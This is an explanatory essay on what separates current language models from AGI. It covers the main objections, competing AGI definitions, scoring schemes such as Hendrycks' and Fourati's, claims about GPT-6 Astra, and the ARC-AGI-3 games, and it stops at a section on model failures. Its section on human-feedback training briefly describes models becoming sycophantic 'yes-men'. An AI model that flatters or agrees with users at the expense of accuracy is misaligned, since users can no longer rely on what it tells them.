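# What separates current large language models from artificial general intelligence: self-improvement, independent thinking, autonomy and empathy

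## The objections, and how to judge them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI with the breadth and level of human ability. A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People have disagreed about whether such a model could be AGI since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test.

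People who reject such claims are often just as imprecise. They usually say that models cannot improve themselves without human help, cannot think independently, cannot act on their own for long, and have no empathy. Each of these objections can mean several things, some easy to test and some perhaps impossible.

### What the objectors say

Three of the four objections appear together in *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans* (Nelson, 2023), an essay in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. John P. Nelson argued that ChatGPT "can't learn, improve or even stay up to date without humans". People have to supply the text and mark the answers as good or bad, so the model would always need them in order to get better. As evidence, Nelson reported that ChatGPT made only a few mistakes when summarizing the plot of *The Lord of the Rings* but garbled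 *The Pirates of Penzance* and Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, although Wikipedia covers both. Nelson inferred that a model needs human feedback on a topic as well as text about it. The essay relied on a handful of prompts to a 2023 model, and the inference is loose because thinner coverage in the training text would explain the same failures.

"Thinking independently" covers several different complaints. Nelson's was about judgement: ChatGPT could not weigh arguments "on its own", and could only produce text resembling what people write when they do. In their March 2023 essay *AI Unravelled*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull complained that such systems either endorse anything or show "non-commitment to any decisions and indifference to consequences". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was concerned with originality when he called models "yes-men on servers",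 as Fortune (2025) reported. Wolf thinks that a scientific breakthrough begins with a question nobody else has dared to ask, and that an agreeable system is unlikely to ask it. The philosopher Anthony Chemero objects that nothing matters to a model. SciTechDaily, reporting on a November 2023 paper, quoted Chemero as saying that models "don't give a damn". A model could pass a good test of judgement and fail one of originality, and neither result would be much evidence for or against Chemero's complaint.

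Early evidence supported the objection that language models lack autonomy. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, described add-ons to GPT-4 that split an instruction such as "design and build a website" into subtasks and worked through them. These systems frequently failed to reach the goal. The objection has since shifted to how long AI can work independently. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Its evidence ends before December 2025, so the entry states the objection clearly but may not describe current models.

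Anat Perry, who studies empathy at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, makes the empathy objection in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). In later remarks reported by Nautilus, she said that when a chatbot says it feels your pain, "it's just faking it". She accepts that chatbots can express cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person feels or thinks, and that they can signal a wish to relieve someone's distress. But she thinks they lack affective empathy, which means feeling something in response to what another person feels, and she links that to having lived a life.

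Writers still tend to present these complaints together. *Education Paradigm Shift To Maintain Human Competitive Advantage Over AI* (2025) lists a lack of agency, personal positions and genuine emotional expression, a habit of pleasing the user, and a tendency to forget old material when trained on new material bit by bit. These failings have different causes, and a model could lose any one of them and keep the others.

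### How developers make and run a model

Developers start by collecting a huge amount of text from the internet and cleaning it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model receives stretches of text and predicts what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

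The essay in The Conversation gives a toy example of how prediction can mislead a model. Three of its seven training sentences about bears say that bears are secretly robots, and the other four each say something different and sensible. A model trained on those seven would lean towards robots, because that sequence of words is the most frequent. The objection about independent thought starts from this reliance on training text, since a model that learns from what other people wrote may only be reshuffling it. Part of the empathy objection starts here too, because a model that has processed many messages of condolence can produce another without having lost anybody.

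Next comes training on human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they preferred more likely. This work can be grim. Nelson cited a *Time* investigation into Kenyan workers who spent thousands of hours reading and labelling violent and racist text, for no more than two dollars an hour, so that ChatGPT would learn not to copy it. The claim that models cannot improve without people comes mostly from this stage, as does the complaint that they are "yes-men". If raters like agreement, training will favour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Similarly, if people rewarded a model for warm replies, its warmth is weak evidence that it feels anything.

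Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a program, and a verifier, such as a set of software tests, checks whether the answer is right. Training then strengthens whatever led to the right answers. People don't have to mark each attempt, but they still choose the tasks, write the checks and start the training run. The self-improvement objection therefore still applies, but anyone who makes it in 2026 has to say which of those jobs a model cannot take over.

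People say that models cannot learn because their weights normally stay fixed after training, while people use them. If a user corrects a mistake on Monday, the correction is still available on Tuesday only if some software has saved it. Developers can retrain the model later or connect it to a database of recent facts, but a conversation by itself doesn't change the weights. Defenders of the technology point to notes and other external memory, but *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such memory is only weakly integrated into the model's core reasoning.

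A running model does have a context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the user's question, the earlier conversation, any documents, and the model's own working. Writing out this working can change the answer. Bengio and colleagues give a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered straight away gave "a sugar cube", while one that wrote out intermediate steps went through a pencil and a candle before arriving at a coffee bean.

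A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs, mostly text into text. To make it an agent, which uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal it has been given, developers put software called a harness around it. The harness sends the model the goal and a list of tools. If the model outputs a request to open a file, for example, the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the context window and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or something stops it. The autonomy objection comes from this arrangement, because a person normally supplies the goal, the harness keeps the loop going, and an early mistake can still be in the context window many steps later.

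The harness can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The average human tester scores an estimated 48%.

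### A procedure for judging an objection

The same five steps work for each of the four objections.

1. Make the claim precise. "Models cannot improve themselves" might mean that a person has to mark the answers, or that people have to be involved anywhere at all. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which a model repeatedly raises its own capabilities without continuous human supervision, and allows outside help from verifiers and teacher models. Nelson counted even the people who build and power the hardware. Few human beings would meet that standard of independence.

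2. Ask whether the chosen definition of AGI includes the capability. Among the proposals that Baum and Villasenor collected, OpenAI's requires high autonomy, one from *The Economist* asks only for human-level performance on intellectual tasks, and a 2020 list of necessary attributes includes emotion.

3. Name a test, and say in advance which result would count against the objection. There is no generally accepted test for AGI as a whole, as the AGI Society points out, but there are decent tests for many single capabilities. Sometimes this step shows that no test is available. If the claim is that a model feels nothing, then no number of kind and perceptive replies will refute it, and the argument has moved from measurement to philosophy.

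4. Read the result, and look at how the testers got it. A score of zero over many attempts usually points to a broken task and not to an incapable agent, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In one case the task asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the checking software looked in one particular place. Success can mislead as well. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times running only about 42% of the time, so a single good demonstration says little about reliability. The model's name and the date matter too, because a failure in 2023 may tell us nothing about a model from this autumn.

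5. Find out whether the result belongs to the model alone or to the model with its harness. Strictly speaking, no agent runs without a harness of some kind, so in practice the question is how much the harness contributes.

GPT-6 Astra's results show why the last step needs some care. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for it on the same set of games. With the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra reached 62.7%. With a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it reached 99.9%. ARC Prize, the organisation that built the test, thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness. But it now publishes both scores, because the first shows how models compare under one minimal interface and the second shows how well a model does with the memory features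 its maker designed for it.

The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems to overstate the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in July but scored 38.3%, though on a different set of games. Most of the gap between that score and 99.9% probably comes from the model. A related mistake is to credit one model with another's work. As the AGI Society notes, an unreleased internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and verified it.

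An objection that has gone through these steps may turn out to be no longer true, true but irrelevant to general intelligence, or true and relevant. Suppose a family is arguing about whether Ana can drive. Her uncle says that she has never been on a motorway, cannot repair an engine, and cannot read a number plate across the street. The first objection was true in March, but she has driven on motorways every week since. The second is true but irrelevant, because by "can drive" the family means getting safely around on ordinary roads. (It would be relevant if they meant crossing a desert alone.) The third is true and relevant to whether she can drive safely.

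With glasses, though, Ana can read the number plate, and the examiner lets her wear them. The examiner would not pass her if an instructor beside her worked a second set of pedals. A harness that only preserves a model's own notes looks more like the glasses, and one that contains an engineer's strategy for the task looks more like the instructor. Many harnesses fall in between.

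## Choosing a definition of AGI

Whether a lack of empathy, for example, counts against a model depends on how one defines AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in an article on automated arms manufacture and the risks of technology, but almost nobody noticed. A few years later, a group of researchers came up with it again while looking for a book title. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, "AI" by then covered chess programs and spam filters. The researchers wanted a name for the field's original ambition, a machine with the full range of human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The name stuck, but it did not specify how general or how intelligent the machine had to be.

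### What each definition requires

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model that drafts excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to prompt every clause would not be autonomous enough to qualify. The definition doesn't specify how to measure "most" work. If it means most hours worked, the system might also need robot bodies, because so many people cook, drive, build and nurse for a living.

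The radio programme Science Friday quotes Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, as saying that AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition is easier to meet than the charter's in one way, because it leaves out physical work, and much harder in another, because "any" includes the work of the best mathematicians and novelists.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by performance, from "no AI" through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, and separately records whether each system is narrow or general. "Emerging AGI" only has to be "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. ChatGPT already qualified in 2023. "Competent AGI" has to be at least as good as the median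 skilled adult. But Morris told Scientific American that researchers were still working out which tasks to use for the comparison, so two people could grade the same model differently.

ARC Prize, the organisation that built the puzzle games described earlier, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a human can. What a model already knows matters little under this definition, because a developer can always add knowledge with more training text. If one model learned to play a new card game well in ten rounds and another needed ten million, ARC Prize would consider the first much more intelligent.

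Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that tests of this kind are a poor guide to usefulness. They compared models' scores on the first two ARC tests with ratings from human users and found that users did not necessarily prefer the models that scored higher. They propose measuring generality directly, as a model's expected performance over a wide distribution of tasks. This is closer to what users care about, but someone still has to choose the tasks and how often each one appears.

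*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the breadth and depth of that person's abilities. Because the comparison is with one educated person, an AGI doesn't need to know everything the world's specialists collectively know. The standard doesn't include motor skills, touch or economic value.

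Other writers think AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time were AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as independent, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be general though barely articulate. In this view, predicting the next word is a special training task because doing it well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

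One objection is that brain damage can destroy a person's language but leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess, so language is a separate faculty in people. Agüera y Arcas answers that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in models. That may be right, and it is a reasonable account of the "G" in AGI. But most people who ask whether AGI has arrived also want to know how capable the models are.

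Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) do make a claim about level in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, seven months before Astra. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They base this on behaviour, comparing what models can do with what people can do. Knowing how developers trained a model doesn't tell us which abilities it ended up with, so the fact that engineers built these systems to predict text and know how the training works, whereas nobody designed the human mind, doesn't by itself make the comparison unfair.

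The table shows which of the four disputed capabilities each definition requires, whether by name or because a system could not meet the definition without it.

| Definition | Self-improvement | Independent thought | Autonomy | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | Only as far as paid work needs it | Yes | Only as far as paid work needs it |
| Hassabis | By implication, since AI research is a cognitive task | By implication | No | Cognitive empathy, by implication |
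| *Levels of AGI* | No, though learning new skills counts | No | No | No |
| ARC Prize | No, though learning new skills is the main requirement | Yes, on unfamiliar problems | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, though storing new memories is 10% of the score | Yes, on unfamiliar problems | No, though planning counts | Cognitive empathy, as part of reasoning |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | No | No | No | No |
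| Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

None of the seven definitions in the table requires affective empathy. The 2020 list of attributes mentioned earlier does include emotion, but people who think that an AGI must feel something should say that they are using an unusual definition. None of the seven includes self-improvement either. Several include learning, but that is a much weaker requirement than building a better version of oneself. The closest criterion is how much AI speeds up scientific research, a yardstick that Huxiu attributes to Anthropic.

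The choice of definition matters most for autonomy. A model that did brilliant work, but only on request, could count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but would not under OpenAI's charter.

The Hendrycks definition is probably the most useful for judging the four objections, because it breaks general intelligence into parts that people can test one at a time. The charter's definition is better for someone who mainly wants to know about jobs. A third option is to drop the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up AGI as a goal, partly because it creates an "illusion of consensus". For example, two people can agree that AGI is five years away but expect quite different machines.

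### How the Hendrycks score works

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results by looking at which abilities tend to go together, and most intelligence tests that clinicians give now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, make each worth 10% of the score, and test models on tasks adapted from tests for people. A system that scores 100% is AGI by their definition.

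| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

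GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning accounts for 7 of those points, mathematics and hearing for 6 each, vision for 4, reading and writing together for 4, working memory for 2 and general knowledge for 1. The other three abilities did not improve, including memory storage, which stayed at zero.

Two of the four objections concern only a small part of this total. Reasoning about new problems accounts for 10% and covers five skills: deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback, and theory of mind, which is roughly cognitive empathy. A model with no cognitive empathy could therefore still score well over 90%, but it would not be AGI because the definition requires 100%.

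The scores are from 2025, and developers have since released better models. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can score a newer model by hand, because the framework describes the kinds of task to use instead of a fixed set of questions, but two testers might choose different questions and get different totals.

The equal weights are also a choice, which Hendrycks and colleagues made to reward breadth. Someone might reasonably think that reasoning matters more than reaction time. If we drop speed and count reasoning twice, GPT-5 gets 61% and GPT-4 gets 24%, so the gap between them grows from 30 points to 37.

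A pass mark of 100% is also odd for a definition that takes human adults as its standard. A well-educated person who was born deaf might score close to zero on hearing and speech, but that wouldn't mean they lacked general intelligence.

### What the coherence measure changes

A high average can hide a complete failure in one ability. If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its average is 90. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0, because a single zero makes the product 0.

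Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence should not be measured with an ordinary average, because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and a high score in mathematics cannot make up for forgetting every lesson overnight.

The ordinary average and the geometric mean belong to one family of formulas. Write each score as a number *s* between 0 and 1, and choose an exponent *p*:

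M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

At *p* = 1, M(*p*) is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, so the geometric mean replaces it. At *p* = −1, M(*p*) is the harmonic mean, which depends almost entirely on the weakest scores. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(*p*) over *p* from −1 to 1.

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Coherence measure |
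|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, not the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

GPT-5 gets 16% at *p* = 0 only because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. Otherwise, its zero for memory storage would make the geometric mean zero. The tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25, so the system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets 25% at *p* = 0. If the replacement were one billionth, that system would get about 13% and GPT-5 about 8%. The 24% therefore depends partly on Fourati's choice of replacement value.

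The measure also rises sharply when the weakest ability improves. In Fourati's example, GPT-5's memory storage score goes from 0 to 30% of full marks while its other scores stay the same. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would jump from 16% to more than 50%. A developer who wanted a better coherence score would therefore work on memory first.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that its scores are similar to some test results. GPT-5's 24% is fairly close to the 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence because it involves only two models, each matched with a different test, and there is no reason why a percentage of puzzles solved should match a percentage of human ability.

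The example of the deaf adult is an even bigger problem for the coherence measure. With full marks on the other nine abilities, that person would score about 38%. Fourati's argument is a good one for memory and reasoning, which many other abilities rely on, but the formula treats hearing the same way.

The choice of measure affects how far away AGI seems, but not which systems count as AGI. In 2025, GPT-5 was more than halfway there by one measure and about a quarter of the way by the other. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, so a system that lacks one ability fails their definition whether it scores 90% or 38%.

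### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

At a press briefing before Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The contract was with Microsoft, and a fixed term has replaced its AGI clause, according to Huxiu. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

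Brockman was more direct in an interview that the AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang then said on 8 September that AGI had arrived. His company had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips and 400,000 more were on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). That interest is a good reason to ask for a test, though it doesn't make the claim false.

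Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, so we can try the ones above. By the definitions of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig and of Chen and colleagues, AGI existed before Astra, as did "emerging AGI" on DeepMind's scale. To meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, Astra would have to outperform people at most paid work without supervision, and its scores on tests of office and computer work don't show that it does. ARC Prize warned that even a near-perfect result on its games, which Astra achieved with the more generous harness, does not prove AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues had not published a score for any model after GPT-5. So no one has shown that any of these definitions puts the line between Astra and earlier models, where Brockman and Huang put it.

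The AGI Society compared Astra with a longer list of tests. The Turing Test requires a machine to converse like a human, and the Lovelace Test requires it to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. In the coffee test, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into a stranger's home and make coffee. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities. The comparison is good evidence that Astra is capable in many areas, but it has too many gaps to settle whether Astra is AGI.

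One test on the Society's list has money riding on it. In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic about generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if they can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list the tasks:

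1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Do much the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
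7. Write Pulitzer-standard books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-standard screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human help, so they test autonomy as well as originality. Tasks 1 and 2 need some cognitive empathy. Developers may adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide.

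Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, though failure would prove much less. They say you might expect ordinary adults to do four of the tasks, while two need expert ability and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. To pass, a system would have to complete at least two of those last four, and most Nobel laureates would probably fail the test.

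On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. His claim looks most open to challenge on the tenth task, because within days OpenAI announced that Astra had formalised and verified its Navier–Stokes proof. However, the clarified rules require a system to convert 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics, so one proof is not enough to complete the task.

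In October OpenAI published many more mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) thought that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of proof-checking software, with no generality outside mathematics. OpenAI had not revealed enough about its method, he thought, for anyone to tell which. Marcus is right that even impressive proofs in one field don't demonstrate breadth. They could still count towards the ninth task if the judges accept mathematics as science.

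Some people who helped establish AGI as a field also objected. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what Goertzel could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first complaint doesn't show that Astra falls short of a human-level definition, since a machine meets that definition if it can do whatever a capable person can do. The lack of creativity is a more serious objection, at least for anyone who accepts Hassabis's definition.

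Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. It would be more compact than a human being, have read far less, and learn and reason much better. This resembles ARC Prize's standard, but Bach also counts everything that went into training the model. A system that learned much better than we do would be well past human level, so Bach's requirement goes beyond AGI as most of these definitions describe it.

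Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American in 2024 that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argued that different problems need different abilities, and that some abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She said this two years before Astra, but she was still writing about the limits of AI in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026).

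If Gopnik is right, Brockman and Huang are wrong, but so is anyone who says that models lack the general intelligence that people have, and we can only ask about particular abilities. Psychologists who disagree with her point out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But a machine can evidently be strong in one ability and weak in another, even when the two go together in people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories.

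### Moving the goalposts or lowering the bar

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever machines meet it. Musser notes that the field redefined the boundary between human and machine each time programs beat human champions at chess and Go. Chen and colleagues say a hypothesis resembles a dogma when its defenders revise it after each new AI success. The sceptics answer that companies are lowering the standard until their products meet it. We can test either charge by comparing what the same people said before and after a result.

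People sometimes redefine AGI because experience has shown that an earlier test was a bad one. Before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, it was reasonable to think that winning would take broad intelligence. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so its win showed that chess was a bad test of general intelligence. Similarly, ARC Prize has released harder tests as models improved, but it has always aimed to measure efficient learning.

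Marcus has been fairly consistent about what AGI means. Years ago he proposed that it should have "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he describes the Hendrycks definition, which he signed, as extremely close to that. His bet with Brundage has had the same ten tasks and pass mark since 2024. The one notable change was to soften the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns about it.

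There is better evidence that definitions of AGI have become less demanding. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Sceptics have accepted this change too. Marcus and Brundage left out tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen so that their bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

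TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang declared AGI twice in 2026, and that his evidence the first time was the popularity of AI agents. That would be weak evidence under any of the definitions above, since a product can be popular without being general. The change is easier to see at OpenAI, which had defined AGI in its charter. Brockman could have argued that Astra met that definition, but instead he called AGI a spiritual concept and welcomed everyone to the AGI era.

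## Testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar task

Some people who deny that models think independently mean that models only recall their training text. That text is so large that almost any question resembles something in it, so a good answer may be a slightly altered copy. High scores on law exams or programming tests don't rule this out, because the training text contains many similar exams and programs.

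François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, addressed this problem in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. By then AI programs could beat the best human players at Go, but only after practising on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. If enough practice data can produce skill at almost any single task, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, using problems "for which it was neither explicitly designed nor trained" (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

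Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old puzzles shouldn't help. For about five years, making language models bigger barely raised their scores. Scores rose in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which work through a problem before answering.

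The puzzles became familiar to models. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, perhaps by accident. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing its next test, ARC Prize reports that when its testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think some puzzles as grids of digits, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours for those digits, but this information was not in the prompt.

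### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The grid changes only after a move, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. Reaching the hidden goal starts the next level, which usually combines earlier rules with new ones.

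The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and they avoided copying existing games. Players need only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and that some things can be inside others. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes beats it. Later levels must be hard enough that a program making a million random moves does not win.

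*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test. One of the public games, in which the player dips a container in paint, shows how they fit together:

- **Exploration** means trying things to get information, such as pressing a key and seeing the container turn.
- **Modelling** means working out a rule that predicts what will happen, such as that the container's direction determines where the paint goes.
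- **Goal-setting** means working out what counts as success, here copying a pattern in the corner of the screen.
- **Planning and execution** means choosing the right turns and dips, and changing the plan if it fails.

This is a limited kind of goal-setting. The standard prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so the model only has to discover what winning involves.

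ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco to find out how well people do. The paper reports 486 participants across 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458, and later announcements give about 500. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants had one attempt at each game. They received at least $115, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level.

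ARC Prize's frequent claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people collectively, but most attempts failed. In the data for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The public games are also easier than the private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores.

### How the scoring works

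The score for a completed level is the human number of actions divided by the AI's number of actions, squared. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1%. An AI that took 20 actions would score 25%. Squaring the ratio makes blundering around expensive. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions. (In an official run the AI in the first example would actually score zero for the level, since ARC Prize set a cutoff at five times the human number of actions.)

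Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the fifth is worth 5/15. An AI that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%. The total score is the average over all the games.

Accounts differ on which human supplies the baseline because ARC Prize changed it. The March scores below use the original baseline, the second-best of the people who tried the game. In April ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level, and scores from May onwards use that. One reason for the switch was that the second-best player had often been lucky. On at least one level, an unlucky first choice ruled out the shortest route. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very good play on one level could make up for weaker play on another. Together the changes added only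 about half a percentage point to scores.

The median covers only players who completed the level, not those who got stuck, so a typical tester would score well below 100%. OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is about what you would expect when more than half of attempts fail.

### Why models failed in the spring

In March the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok 4.20 scored zero. In May the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. To find out why these two models scored so low, ARC Prize collected 160 recordings of them playing, with their written reasoning. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three kinds of failure.

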